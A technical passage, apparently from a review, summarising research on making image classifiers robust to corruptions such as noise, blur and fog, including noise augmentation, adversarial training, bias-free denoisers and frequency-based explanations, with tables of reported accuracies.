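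The adversarially trained model reached 83.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C's Gaussian noise, which moves images between 22 and 53 times as far as the changes it was trained on. The flat-boundary formula makes this less surprising. If the nearest error is at least 0.1 away, noise at σ = 0.1 causes errors at most 16% of the time, even though it moves the image by about 5.5, because most of that movement is parallel to the boundary.

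### Mixing clean and noisy images

A simple remedy for σ-overfitting is to add noise to only half the images in each training batch. Kireev and colleagues' model trained this way was 85.0% accurate over all 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, compared with 80.5% for the model trained with noise on every image. It was also more accurate on clean images, at 93.2% against 92.5%.

These two models also trained at different noise strengths, σ = 0.05 for the all-noisy model and σ = 0.1 for the half-noisy one. Kireev and colleagues tried the same five values of σ with each method and kept the one that scored best on the test corruptions. Since σ = 0.1 was among the five, an all-noisy model at that strength can't have scored above the 80.5% reached at σ = 0.05. Leaving half the images clean at σ = 0.1 therefore raised the score by at least 4.5 points.

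Much of the gain was on images without added noise. Accuracy rose from 72.0% to 82.2% on motion blur, but only from 87.8% to 90.8% on Gaussian noise. The model trained only on noisy images had done worse on motion blur than the ordinary model, which scored 79.1%.

The difference was larger on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 categories and larger images. The accuracies below, in per cent, average over the 15 corruptions:

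| Training | Clean images | Level 1 | Level 5 | All five levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 86.6 | 70.9 | 25.4 | 47.5 |
| Noise on every image | 86.4 | 70.1 | 25.3 | 46.7 |
| Noise on half the images | 83.8 | 73.8 | 34.8 | 55.2 |

For the all-noisy method, Kireev and colleagues tried ten strengths from σ = 0.001 to σ = 0.6, and the weakest did best. Noise at σ = 0.001 is about a quarter of one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness values, so that model trained on almost clean images. It scored 0.8 points lower than training without noise, which they attribute to σ-overfitting, but a gap that small could also be chance variation between training runs. The other nine strengths are better evidence for their view, because none beat the weakest and so all scored below training without noise.

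Half-noisy training raised accuracy by 7.7 points on average, and by more at level 5 than at level 1, but lowered accuracy on clean images by 2.8 points. The model's loss under Gaussian noise peaked near σ = 0.2, where it was about 1.6 times as high as at σ = 0.45. A model trained on clean images and on noise may therefore do worse at some strengths in between, even when there is only one type of corruption with a single parameter.

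Image size may be part of the reason. The spread of the shell relative to its radius is $1/\sqrt{2d}$, which is 1.3% for CIFAR-10 and 0.18% for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Noisy versions of large images are therefore even less likely to fall between the clean images and the shell, but Kireev and colleagues did not test whether image size causes the difference between the datasets.

### One strength, several or a continuous range

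Training at several strengths would seem the obvious way to fill the gaps. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, compared it with training at one strength. They started from a ResNet-50 that had already learned ImageNet and continued its training, with noise on half of each batch. One model trained at σ = 0.5. Another drew σ for each noisy image from 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26 and 0.38, the five values in ImageNet-C. Their accuracies on ImageNet-C, in per cent, were:

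| Noise in training | Clean images | Gaussian noise | All 15 corruptions | The 12 corruptions other than noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1 | 29 | 39.2 | 42.3 |
| Five values of σ | 76.1 | 67 | 49.2 | 45.2 |
| σ = 0.5 only | 75.9 | 58 | 49.4 | 47.1 |

The Gaussian noise result is clearly interpolation, because every ImageNet-C level lies between the clean images and σ = 0.5, and the single-strength model had trained on none of them. It still gained 29 points over the original model, about three-quarters of the 38-point gain from training on the exact test values. However, the scores are averages over five levels, so they could hide a weak spot like the one on ImageNet-100.

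The five-strength model was trained and tested at the same strengths, so its 67% doesn't measure transfer between strengths. Testing it at σ = 0.15 or 0.32 would have shown whether training at five strengths also helps at the strengths between them.

Overall, the two models scored almost the same, because the single-strength model did worse on noise but better on other corruptions. Rusak and colleagues concluded that one well-chosen σ is enough. That is reasonable if the goal is a high average over ImageNet-C, but the five-strength model is better by 9 points on Gaussian noise at those five strengths.

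A third option is to draw σ uniformly between zero and an upper limit. For CIFAR-10, a limit of σ = 0.1 produces noisy images at all distances from 0 to about 5.5 from the originals, so in principle there are no gaps. Ford and colleagues trained an Inception v3 this way, adding noise to every image with a limit of σ = 0.4. Rusak and colleagues compared their method with those published results, using the same architecture and the saved ImageNet-C files. On Gaussian noise, training at σ = 0.4 alone raised accuracy from 42.0% to 60.8%, while training on the continuous range had raised it by less than 4 points.

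These results don't establish that training at one strength beats training over a range, because the two studies also differed in other ways. Ford and colleagues trained from random starting weights, whereas Rusak and colleagues started with a trained model and kept half of each batch clean. The starting weights matter on their own, since Rusak and colleagues got worse results when they tried noise training from random weights on ResNet-50. Ford and colleagues' model also scored low on the saved files mostly because of JPEG compression, not because its training had left out some strengths. A fair comparison would keep the starting weights, the share of clean images and the upper limit on σ the same, and vary only how σ is drawn.

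### Extrapolation without bias terms

The most detailed evidence on extrapolation comes from denoisers, networks that estimate the clean image from a noisy one. *Robust and interpretable blind image denoising via bias-free convolutional neural networks* (Mohan, Simoncelli and colleagues, 2019) found that ordinary denoisers work well within the range of noise levels they were trained on and fail abruptly beyond it. The paper traced the failure to bias terms, the constants a network adds at each layer.

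Their networks are made of weighted sums, added constants and rectifiers, which replace negative values with zero. For any particular noisy image $y$, such a network amounts to

$$f(y)=A_y\,y+b_y,$$

where the matrix $A_y$ turns each output pixel into a weighted average of input pixels, and $b_y$ is the combined effect of all the constants. Both depend on which rectifiers are active. Mohan and colleagues measured the two parts separately. Within the training range, $b_y$ was small and the weighted averages did most of the work. Beyond it, $b_y$ grew rapidly as the quality of the output collapsed.

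That correlation alone would not prove that the constants cause the failure, so they also built each of four architectures without the constants and compared the two versions over several training ranges. In every case, the network with these bias terms deteriorated sharply outside its training range, while the bias-free version continued to work well. In one example, both versions were trained on noise with σ between 0 and 10 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. At σ = 90, the ordinary network did badly, while the bias-free one matched the state of the art at the time. On a scale of 0 to 1, this is an extrapolation from σ = 0.04 to σ = 0.35, which is close to the strongest noise in ImageNet-C.

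Removing the constants gives the network a scaling property. Multiplying the input by a positive number α multiplies every weighted sum by α and leaves the sign of each one unchanged, so the same rectifiers stay active. It follows that

$$f(\alpha y)=\alpha f(y).$$

Suppose $y$ has noise of σ = 90. Dividing it by 9 gives a picture with one-ninth of the contrast and noise of σ = 10, which is within the training range. Since $f(y)=9f(y/9)$, removing heavy noise from a normal picture is the same problem for this network as removing mild noise from a very faint one. This equivalence doesn't hold for a network with bias terms, because those terms don't scale with the input.

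The scaling property doesn't make the task easy, because the faint picture is just as hard to see through the noise and few training images are that faint. Mohan and colleagues find that the constants prevent generalisation, but acknowledge that they have not fully explained why the bias-free networks generalise so well.

A bias-free denoiser keeps some of the independent patterns in its input and discards the rest, along with the noise they contain. If it keeps $k$ of them, the remaining squared error is roughly proportional to $\sigma^2k$, where $\sigma$ is the noise level. In measurements, $k$ fell approximately as $1/\sigma$, so the squared error grows roughly with $\sigma$ rather than $\sigma^2$. The PSNR of the denoised image therefore falls about half as fast as that of the noisy image. Between $\sigma = 10$ and $\sigma = 90$, the noisy image loses 19.1 dB, and by this rule the denoised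 image loses only about 9.5 dB. The rule held even for networks trained only on noise up to $\sigma = 10$.

*Small, Bias-Free, Blind and Convolutional Denoiser* (Markou, 2026) applied the same idea to a more modern design with 0.82 million parameters. Its training noise ranged from zero to a limit that rose gradually to σ = 64, on the same 0 to 255 scale. Its output had a PSNR of 40.9 dB at σ = 5 and 28.9 dB at σ = 65, just above the training limit. PSNR then fell smoothly to 22.8 dB at σ = 150 and 20.0 dB at σ = 200, about three times the training limit.

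The improvement over the noisy input shows more clearly where performance begins to suffer outside the training range. It rose from 6.7 dB at σ = 5 to nearly 16 dB around the training limit, then fell to 12.6 dB at σ = 200. Under Mohan and colleagues' rule, it should have kept growing. Clipping is a likely reason for the difference. Markou clips each noisy image to the range from black to white before the network receives it, and at σ = 200 more than half of the noise values would push a mid-grey pixel out of that range. The clipped noise differs from the training noise in form as well as strength, and the scaling property can't correct for that. Markou tested only one trained network, without a matching network that had bias terms, so the results are consistent with a benefit from removing those terms but aren't a second controlled test of it.

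Markou found that one layer normalisation step, a common component that rescales a network's internal values for each image, was enough to remove the scaling property. Neither study tested classifiers.

The trick has no obvious counterpart for blur. Dividing a blurred image by 9 makes it fainter but leaves the blur just as wide, so it can't turn strong blur into mild blur. Mohan and colleagues' preliminary results are consistent with this. They trained networks to remove blur and noise together, and the bias-free versions extrapolated to new noise levels when the blur stayed the same but did no better than ordinary networks on unseen blur levels.

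## Does training on one kind of corruption help against another?

Training on one corruption can help against others, but how much it helps varies widely between experiments. Some networks became very accurate on one type of noise but did no better than chance on another. Others, trained on Gaussian noise, also improved on blur, frost and JPEG compression. The experiments differed in noise strength, the share of clean images and the starting weights. Noise strength is the most likely reason for the disagreement, though none of the studies below tested its effect in isolation.

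Early results were discouraging. Vasiljevic and colleagues (2016), in *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks*, found that fine-tuning a network on one type of blur was not enough to prepare it for other types. Fine-tuning is further training of a network that has already learned from ordinary images. *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017) reported a similar result for noise in preliminary experiments. Fine-tuning on uniform noise, in which all values between two limits are equally likely, did not improve accuracy on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns randomly chosen pixels black or white.

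### Better than people on one noise, at chance on another

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) followed up with a much larger study, *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*. They reduced ImageNet to 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car and chair, and trained a separate ResNet-50 from random starting weights on each of nine versions of the images. The versions were ordinary colour, greyscale, low contrast, blur, a filter that keeps only fine detail, phase noise (which scrambles how the patterns in an image line up), rotation, salt-and-pepper noise and uniform noise.

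For each training image, the program picked a strength at random from the levels used in testing, so each network had already trained on the strengths of its own corruption that it was tested on. The team tested every network on every corruption at an intermediate strength. They also tested people, usually five or six per corruption. Each person saw an image for 200 milliseconds, followed by a burst of noise to limit further processing, and then chose one of the 16 categories.

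These are some of the accuracies, in per cent. Random guessing would score 6.25%.

| Training images | Clean colour photographs | Uniform noise | Salt-and-pepper noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean colour photographs | 96.7 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| Uniform noise | 8.1 | 80.3 | 6.2 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 10.4 | 10.2 | 79.4 |
| Half clean colour, half uniform noise | 97.9 | 84.6 | 6.2 |
| Half uniform, half salt-and-pepper noise | 10.2 | 85.4 | 89.6 |
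| All versions except uniform noise | 95.5 | 11.0 | 78.6 |
| All versions except salt-and-pepper noise | 95.9 | 71.5 | 13.6 |
| (People) | 88.5 | 45.6 | not tested |

The network trained on uniform noise was far more accurate than people on that noise, but it performed at chance on salt-and-pepper noise, which looks much like uniform noise to a person. It also did little better than chance on clean colour photographs. Its training images included none of these, because all of them were converted to greyscale and had their contrast cut to 30% before the noise was added.

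A ResNet-50 trained on both noises was at least 85% accurate on each, so it has enough capacity to handle both. Yet even networks trained on eight of the nine versions were only 11.0% or 13.6% accurate on the noise left out, though they did well on the eight they trained on.

The mixed networks appear to do better than the specialised ones even on the noise the specialised ones were trained on, but they trained for 200 passes through the data instead of 100. A network trained for 200 passes on uniform noise alone reached 89.8% on that noise, higher than either network in the table trained on a mixture that included it. Geirhos and colleagues therefore credit most of the improvement to longer training.

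Training on one corruption did help against another in a few cases. At 5% contrast, accuracy was 13.1% for the network trained on colour photographs and 29.0% for the one trained on uniform noise. But the uniform-noise images already had reduced contrast, so the gain is partly transfer from one strength of contrast reduction to another. Training on a corruption could also lower accuracy on other images. The network trained on low-contrast grey images was 94.1% accurate on full-contrast greyscale photographs but only 50.0% accurate on colour ones.

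Geirhos and colleagues concluded that augmenting training data with corrupted images may not be enough for general robustness. Developers can't train a model on every possible corruption because the number is unlimited, whereas people cope with many they have never seen.

### Gaussian noise and the other corruptions in ImageNet-C

Two years later, Rusak and colleagues reported the opposite. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 while adding Gaussian noise (σ = 0.5) to half the images in each batch, and its accuracy on the 12 non-noise corruptions in ImageNet-C rose from 42.3% to 47.1%.

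They also fine-tuned a network on speckle noise, which is stronger in bright pixels than in dark ones. Speckle is one of ImageNet-C's validation corruptions, so this network had not trained on any of the 15 test corruptions. Here are the accuracies for each corruption, in per cent, averaged over five severity levels:

| Test corruption | No noise in training | Speckle noise | Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 |
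|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 29 | 55 | 58 |
| Shot noise | 27 | 58 | 59 |
| Impulse noise | 24 | 49 | 57 |
| Glass blur | 27 | 32 | 38 |
| Pixelation | 45 | 49 | 55 |
| JPEG compression | 53 | 58 | 62 |
| Defocus blur | 39 | 43 | 47 |
| Zoom blur | 36 | 36 | 42 |
| Frost | 38 | 41 | 44 |
| Elastic transformation | 45 | 47 | 50 |
| Motion blur | 39 | 40 | 43 |
| Snow | 33 | 34 | 35 |
| Brightness | 68 | 68 | 68 |
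| Contrast | 39 | 41 | 39 |
| Fog | 46 | 46 | 44 |

The results conflict most directly with those of Geirhos and colleagues on impulse noise, a colour version of salt-and-pepper noise. Training on Gaussian noise raised accuracy on impulse noise by 33 percentage points, about as much as on shot noise. Outside the noise group, changes in accuracy ranged from a gain of 11 points on glass blur to a loss of 2 points on fog, with no gain on brightness and contrast.

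Speckle training raised the average outside the noise group by only about 2 points, compared with almost 5 for Gaussian training. This doesn't show that speckle noise is a worse choice in general, because Rusak and colleagues tuned the strength of their Gaussian noise but used the speckle operator from the ImageNet-C code unchanged. They also trained on speckle noise for 10 passes through the data, versus 30 to 90 for Gaussian noise.

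In another test, they measured how much noise it took to make each network fail. They picked a random noise pattern, increased its strength until the network misclassified the image, and recorded the length of the change. The median length for the original network was 39.0 with Gaussian noise and 39.1 with uniform noise. After training on Gaussian noise, the medians were 74.8 and 74.9, so the benefit carried over completely to uniform noise.

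Fine-tuning at σ = 0.5 also helped Inception v3. Its average accuracy on the 12 other corruptions rose from 42.0% to 47.4%, and its accuracy on fog rose slightly instead of falling as ResNet-50's did. Both models are convolutional networks, which process images through small local filters. Neither Rusak and colleagues nor Geirhos and colleagues tested vision transformers, a later design that compares distant parts of an image directly, so their figures may not apply to newer models.

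### Adversarial noise training

If training on Gaussian noise helps, training on noise designed to cause errors might help more. Rusak and colleagues tested this with adversarial noise training, in which a second, much smaller network generates the noise. This generator learns the distribution of random noise that causes the most errors across all images, whereas ordinary adversarial training looks for a harmful change to each image separately.

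With $\theta$ for the classifier's weights and $\phi$ for the generator's, the two networks have opposing goals:

$$\min_\theta\max_\phi\;\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim p_\phi}\big[\ell(f_\theta(\text{clip}(x+\delta)),y)\big],\qquad \|\delta\|_2=\varepsilon.$$

Here $p_\phi$ is the distribution of the generated noise $\delta$, $\ell$ is the classifier's loss, and $\varepsilon$ is the fixed length of the noise. The training works as follows:

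1. Start with a classifier that has already learned ImageNet, and a generator whose output is Gaussian noise. The generator turns random numbers into noise one pixel at a time, so the noise in one pixel says nothing about its neighbours.
2. Rescale the noise to a length of 135, about the size of the change that Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 makes to an image after clipping.
3. Update the generator to raise the classifier's loss, then update the classifier to lower it, and keep alternating.
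4. Leave half of each batch clean. Add noise from the current generator to 30% of the images and noise from saved earlier versions to the other 20%, so that the classifier doesn't forget how to handle them.
5. Three times per pass through the data, replace the generator with a new one that has trained from scratch against the current classifier. This keeps the generator from settling on a single pattern.

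A second version lets the generator combine random numbers from 3-by-3 pixel blocks, which produces small clumps of noise. The table compares both versions with simpler training. Its column for the three noise corruptions is calculated from the published scores.

| Training | Clean images | All 15 corruptions | 3 noise corruptions | 12 others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 76.1 | 39.2 | 27 | 42.3 |
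| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | 75.9 | 49.4 | 58 | 47.1 |
| Adversarial noise, independent pixels | 76.0 | 51.1 | 65 | 47.7 |
| The same, without earlier generators | 75.7 | 48.9 | 58 | 46.5 |
| Adversarial noise, 3-by-3 clumps | 76.1 | 50.4 | 64 | 47.0 |

Adversarial noise training scored 1.7 points higher overall than plain Gaussian noise, mostly because it did better on noise. On the 12 other corruptions, it scored 0.6 points higher, which could be chance variation between training runs. Without the saved generators, it did slightly worse than plain Gaussian noise on those 12.

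The clumped version raised accuracy on snow from 36% to 39%, which Rusak and colleagues attribute to the clumps looking like snowflakes. Accuracy on defocus and zoom blur fell by about as much, so average accuracy on corruptions outside the noise group did not improve.

The method also worked on DenseNet-121, but it helped less outside the noise group. Accuracy on those 12 other corruptions rose by 2.8 points, from 44.0% to 46.8%, compared with a gain of 5.4 points on ResNet-50. More varied augmentation seems to be a better choice for corruptions unlike noise. AugMix, which adds no noise, scored 50.4% on the same 12 corruptions with a ResNet-50.

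### Can both findings be right?

Rusak and colleagues attribute the conflict to noise strength, noting that Geirhos and colleagues used "vastly higher noise severities". The salt-and-pepper noise is consistent with this, since its eight training levels replaced between 0 and 95% of the pixels, and half of them replaced at least 50%.

At the strength used for testing, Geirhos and colleagues added uniform noise between −0.35 and 0.35, which has a standard deviation of 0.35/√3, or 0.20. They had already cut the image contrast to 30%, so relative to the remaining contrast, the noise was as strong as σ = 0.67 at full contrast. Rusak and colleagues used σ = 0.5, but clipping weakens that noise to a length of 135 on a 224-by-224 image, which is what unclipped noise with σ = 0.35 would give. By this rough estimate, the uniform noise in the test was about twice as strong as the noise that worked well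 for Rusak and colleagues, and some of the training levels were even stronger.

Neither team repeated the other's experiment at a different strength, so this explanation is untested. Rusak and colleagues varied the strength, σ, and found that it mattered a great deal, with the best results near 0.5. This shows that strength affects how much robustness carries over, but not that it caused the 2018 failure.

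Two other differences are easier to assess, because Kireev and colleagues also trained networks from random starting weights on noise, with and without clean images. The table shows how accuracy on salt-and-pepper noise (Geirhos and colleagues) or impulse noise (the others) changed compared with a network trained without noise.

| Training | Starting weights | Share of images without corruption | Training noise | Accuracy before and after |
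|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geirhos and colleagues | Random | None in colour | Uniform, strong | 6.1% → 6.2% |
| Geirhos and colleagues | Random | Half | Uniform, strong | 6.1% → 6.2% |
| Kireev and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Random | None | Gaussian, σ = 0.05 | 51.4% → 76.8% |
| Kireev and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Random | Half | Gaussian, σ = 0.1 | 51.4% → 87.3% |
| Rusak and colleagues, ImageNet | Already trained | Half | Gaussian, σ = 0.5 | 24% → 57% |

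A lack of clean training images can't be the whole explanation. Adding them to the 2018 network's training set fixed its accuracy on clean photographs but left it at chance on salt-and-pepper noise. Kireev and colleagues' network was trained with noise on every image and still gained 25 points on impulse noise.

Including clean images in training matters more for corruptions that don't resemble noise, as the motion blur results in the previous section suggested. On the 12 such corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, Kireev and colleagues' published scores average 80.1% for ordinary training, 79.4% with noise on every training image and 83.9% with noise on half of them.

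The starting weights alone can't explain the conflict either. Kireev and colleagues' networks started from random weights and showed clear transfer, while the fine-tuned networks in *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* showed none between uniform and salt-and-pepper noise. But those fine-tuning experiments were preliminary, and the paper gives no figures for them. Rusak and colleagues got worse results when they started from random weights, but they don't report how much worse.

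In their appendix, Rusak and colleagues also compare their scores with those of Ford and colleagues' Inception v3, the network trained from random weights with noise on every image. That network improved from 39.4% to 43.4% on the 12 corruptions other than noise, as scored on the saved ImageNet-C files. Rusak and colleagues' fine-tuned version at σ = 0.4 improved from 42.0% to 46.9%. The gains of 4.0 and 4.9 points are close, even though the two networks differed greatly on noise. Training from random weights therefore seems to reduce transfer to other kinds of corruption only slightly, at least on Inception v3.

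The difficulty of the tests may matter as much as the training. In the 2018 study, an ordinary network performed at chance on both kinds of noise, so a modest gain in robustness might not have raised its accuracy. ImageNet-C averages results over five severity levels, some of them mild. An ordinary ResNet-50 gets 24% of the impulse-noise images right, compared with 0.1% for guessing among 1,000 categories, so small gains are visible.

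The two findings are therefore compatible. Training on moderate noise helps with other types of noise and, to a lesser degree, with blur and compression, but networks that train on very strong noise may learn something that works only for that noise. To confirm this, researchers would need to repeat the 2018 experiment with weaker noise in training, in testing, and in both.

### Adversarial training with very small changes

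Adversarial training can also make a network more robust to corruptions without training it on any of them. The main setting in adversarial training is the radius, the largest change allowed to an image.

Results from published models suggested that adversarial training reduced accuracy on corrupted images. Rusak and colleagues found that an adversarially trained ResNet-50 was 29.1% accurate on ImageNet-C, compared with 39.2% for the ordinary version. An adversarially trained ResNet-152 with an extra denoising component did worse than the ordinary ResNet-152 on almost every corruption. Its accuracy was 4.6% on fog and 9.3% on contrast, compared with 49.1% and 42.8% for the ordinary model.

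Kireev and colleagues pointed out that such comparisons used ready-made models, whose developers had chosen the radius to resist attacks. They trained their own networks on CIFAR-10 at several radii. With a radius of 8/255, meaning every pixel value can change by up to that amount, accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was 73.8%, slightly below the 74.5% for ordinary training. This radius is common in research on attacks. At a radius of 1/255, or one step on the usual brightness scale, accuracy was 82.7%. The larger radius reduced accuracy on clean images so much that accuracy on corrupted images fell too.

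They got slightly better results by limiting the length of the whole change instead of the change to each pixel value. The next table shows the accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, in per cent, for different limits on that length:

| Limit on length | All 15 corruptions | JPEG compression | Impulse noise | Fog | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 74.6 | 79.3 | 51.5 | 88.5 | 76.4 |
| 0.01 | 78.2 | 86.0 | 58.7 | 86.7 | 72.3 |
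| 0.05 | 81.9 | 89.9 | 66.4 | 80.8 | 65.9 |
| 0.1 | 83.4 | 90.2 | 75.1 | 77.5 | 63.5 |
| 0.5 | 79.4 | 86.7 | 79.7 | 61.5 | 50.5 |
| 1 | 73.7 | 81.5 | 75.0 | 54.1 | 44.0 |

The best limit depends on the corruption. Results on impulse noise are best at a limit of about 0.5, five times the limit that gives the best average. Even the smallest limit worsens results on fog and contrast, and each increase worsens them further.

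With the limit at 0.1, adversarial training scores 83.8% outside the noise group, about the same as half-noisy Gaussian training (83.9%). Gaussian training scores higher over all 15 corruptions (85.0%) only because it does better on the noise group, which includes a corruption it was trained on. For a developer who doesn't know which corruptions to expect, the two methods are about equally good on this dataset.

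The benefit of adversarial training was much smaller on larger images. On ImageNet-100, ordinary training scored 47.5% on the corrupted images. Adversarial training scored 47.7% with a limit on the change to each pixel value and 48.4% with a limit on the total length of the change, while half-noisy Gaussian training scored 55.2%. But a larger network did not reduce the benefit on CIFAR-10. With WRN-28-10, which is much wider than the ResNet-18 used in the other experiments, accuracy on CIFAR-10-C rose from 75.6% to 85.5%.

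Kireev and colleagues also tried relaxed LPIPS adversarial training, which adds a small change to the input and to the outputs of several layers, choosing each to increase the loss. The method is based on LPIPS, which measures the distance between images using a network's internal responses. Finding image changes that stay within a given LPIPS distance is slow, so they dropped the requirement that the internal changes correspond to any real image. Training took 1.8 hours on CIFAR-10, compared with 9.4 for an earlier LPIPS-based method and 0.8 for ordinary training. Accuracy was 84.1% on CIFAR-10-C and 48.8% on the corrupted ImageNet-100 images, only slightly better than adversarial training on the input alone.

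This method also lowered accuracy on fog and contrast, to 76.7% and 62.6% on CIFAR-10-C. Half-noisy Gaussian training lowered them to 78.7% and 66.3%. For comparison, Kireev and colleagues included AdvProp, an earlier method that trains on clean and adversarial images together but keeps separate normalisation layers for each, and uses only the layers for clean images in testing. Its accuracy was 88.2% on fog, almost the same as with ordinary training, but only 68.6% on contrast.

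## Why does robustness carry over to some corruptions and not others?

Training on noise usually helps with JPEG compression and glass blur but often lowers accuracy on fog and low contrast. Researchers explain such patterns in two main ways. One explanation is that training helps against corruptions that affect a network's internal responses in much the same way as the training augmentations. The other is that training on noise makes a network rely less on fine detail, which helps if a corruption damages fine detail but hurts if it damages broad patterns of light and dark. Each explanation accounts for some results that the other doesn't.

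### Similarity to the training images

A classifier can be trained on images very similar to a corruption even when the corruption itself is left out of training. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, trained CIFAR-10 classifiers on blends of several altered copies of each image, using one kind of image operation at a time and never motion blur. Classifiers trained on geometric operations, such as shifting the image sideways, still did much better on motion blur than an ordinary classifier, while those trained on colour operations did no better. Blending shifted copies has an effect similar to motion blur, because a camera that moves during an exposure records many slightly shifted views on top of one another.

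To measure this resemblance, Mintun and colleagues compare what different operations do to a network's features, the numbers in its last layer before the output. They use a network trained with only routine augmentation. If $\hat f(x)$ is the features of an image $x$, they represent an operation $t$ by the average change it makes:

$$f(t)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\hat f(t(x))-\hat f(x)\big].$$

Each operation becomes a point in a space where operations that change the features in the same way lie close together, even if they change different pixels.

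An augmentation scheme produces many operations, so it corresponds to a cloud of points. The minimal sample distance is the distance from the corruption's average point to the nearest augmentation in a sample $A$ from that cloud:

$$d_{\text{MSD}}=\min_{a\in A}\big\|f(a)-\mathbb{E}_{c}[f(c)]\big\|.$$

The distance between the two averages, $\|\mathbb{E}_a[f(a)]-\mathbb{E}_c[f(c)]\|$, can be misleading, although it is a more obvious measure. Suppose the points lie on a line, with 90% of the augmentations at 0, 10% at 10, and the corruption at 10. The average augmentation is at 1, so the averages are 9 apart, but the minimal sample distance is 0 because some augmentations match the corruption exactly.

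Mintun and colleagues tested whether the distance between averages or the minimal sample distance better reflects what a network learns. They trained networks on impulse noise and motion blur mixed in varying proportions, then tested them on impulse noise. As the share of impulse noise in training fell, the distance between averages grew steadily, but the minimal sample distance and the error rate both stayed low until the share was almost zero. A small number of relevant examples was therefore enough to keep the error rate low, at least when those examples came from the test corruption itself.

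Their main test used nine basic operations, five geometric and four that change colour. Each operation can be in or out of a training scheme, which gives 2⁹ = 512 schemes. For every scheme, they trained a network, measured its errors on CIFAR-10-C, and used 100,000 sampled augmentations to find the minimal sample distance to each corruption. They then calculated Spearman's rank correlation between distance and error, which is 1 if a smaller distance always goes with a lower error and 0 if the two orderings are unrelated.

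The correlation was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions and highest for impulse noise (0.90). The exceptions were pixelation (0.35), JPEG compression (0.33) and brightness (0.27). Mintun and colleagues suggest that the features they used represent brightness poorly because it varies so much between ordinary images. The correlation for fog was 0.68 across the 512 schemes, but for AutoAugment, a published mixture of image operations, distance from fog was a poor guide to error.

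Variety might explain part of this correlation, because schemes with more operations are more varied, and variety could reduce errors for some other reason while also making a close match more likely. But the effects of single operations are too specific for variety to explain everything. Solarising, which inverts pixel values above a threshold, turns some dark pixels bright, as impulse noise does. Adding it to a scheme greatly reduced the distance to impulse noise but hardly changed the distance to motion blur. Adding sideways shifts mainly reduced the distance to motion blur.

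Mintun and colleagues provided better evidence of cause by directly changing how similar the training augmentations were to the test corruptions. They drew 100,000 augmentations from AugMix and ranked them by distance to the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C. They then trained networks on the nearest ones, the farthest ones or a random selection. Training on about 1,000 random augmentations matched full AugMix, and training on about 100 of the nearest ones beat it. Accuracy was at best about 1 percentage point higher with the nearest augmentations and about 5 points lower with the farthest. The farthest augmentations may also have been unusually strong or strange, so similarity may not account for the whole difference.

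Many networks use batch normalisation, which rescales internal values using their mean and spread in the training data. Part of the benefit of augmentation may come simply from changing these means and spreads. Mintun and colleagues took a network trained on ordinary images and updated only those values, using augmented images. Errors still correlated with minimal sample distance, though less strongly than after full training.

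*Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs* (2026) tests the effect of similarity in strength by varying the corruption level separately in training and testing. The best training level was about equal to the test level.

Some researchers now treat similarity between training and test corruptions as a problem for evaluation. *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies*, an October 2026 paper on detecting faulty arrangements of objects, tests a classifier on zoomed-out images and images with altered brightness. Its main conclusions are based on a version trained without the zoom, brightness and contrast operations, because a version trained with them might be robust only because the test changes resemble its training. Both versions were trained with blur and noise, which may still have contributed to their robustness.

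### Fine detail and broad patterns

The frequency explanation uses the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of striped wave patterns. Low-frequency waves have a few wide stripes and capture gradual changes, such as a bright sky above dark ground. High-frequency waves have many narrow stripes and capture fine detail, such as fur.

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, used it to test classifiers as follows:

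1. Subtract each clean image from its corrupted copy, take the Fourier transform of the difference, and average the size of each wave over many images. This shows which frequencies the corruption changes.
2. Add a single wave pattern of fixed size to clean test images and record the error rate. Repeat this for every frequency to make a map of the classifier's weak spots.
3. Compare the maps for classifiers with different training.

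Gaussian noise has equal strength at every frequency, on average, but photographs are much stronger at low frequencies than at high ones, so noise obscures fine detail first. Suppose a photograph has power 100 at some low frequency and 1 at a high one, and the noise adds 4 to each. The best linear filter for removing the noise keeps a fraction $S/(S+N)$ of the amplitude at each frequency, where $S$ is the photograph's power and $N$ is the noise's. That is 96% at the low frequency and 20% at the high one. Noise similarly makes fine detail less reliable for a classifier, although a classifier isn't a linear filter.

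Lowering contrast has a different pattern. With $m$ for the image mean and $a$ for the contrast factor (below 1), the difference from the clean image is

$$C(X)-X=(a-1)(X-m).$$

This is a fainter, inverted copy of the photograph, so most of its strength is at low frequencies too. Fog is also concentrated there.

The maps fitted this explanation. An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier was sensitive to waves at all but the lowest frequencies. Training on Gaussian noise and adversarial training each made the classifier much more robust at high frequencies and slightly less robust at the lowest. When Yin and colleagues added noise only in a narrow band of the lowest frequencies, the ordinary classifier made fewer than half as many errors as either of the specially trained ones.

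They also changed the available frequencies directly, by training classifiers behind a filter. A low-pass filter removes fine detail, and a high-pass filter removes the broadest patterns. Here are some of the accuracies on CIFAR-10-C, in per cent:

| Test images | Ordinary training | Gaussian noise training | Low-pass filter | High-pass filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3 | 93.7 | 92.4 | 93.8 |
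| Contrast | 82.3 | 57.0 | 69.2 | 78.1 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 71.9 | 81.9 | 88.1 |
| Defocus blur | 84.6 | 83.7 | 90.6 | 74.9 |
| Motion blur | 80.8 | 77.2 | 86.1 | 72.1 |
| Glass blur | 56.8 | 80.5 | 87.7 | 47.4 |
| Pixelation | 73.2 | 89.8 | 91.6 | 62.3 |
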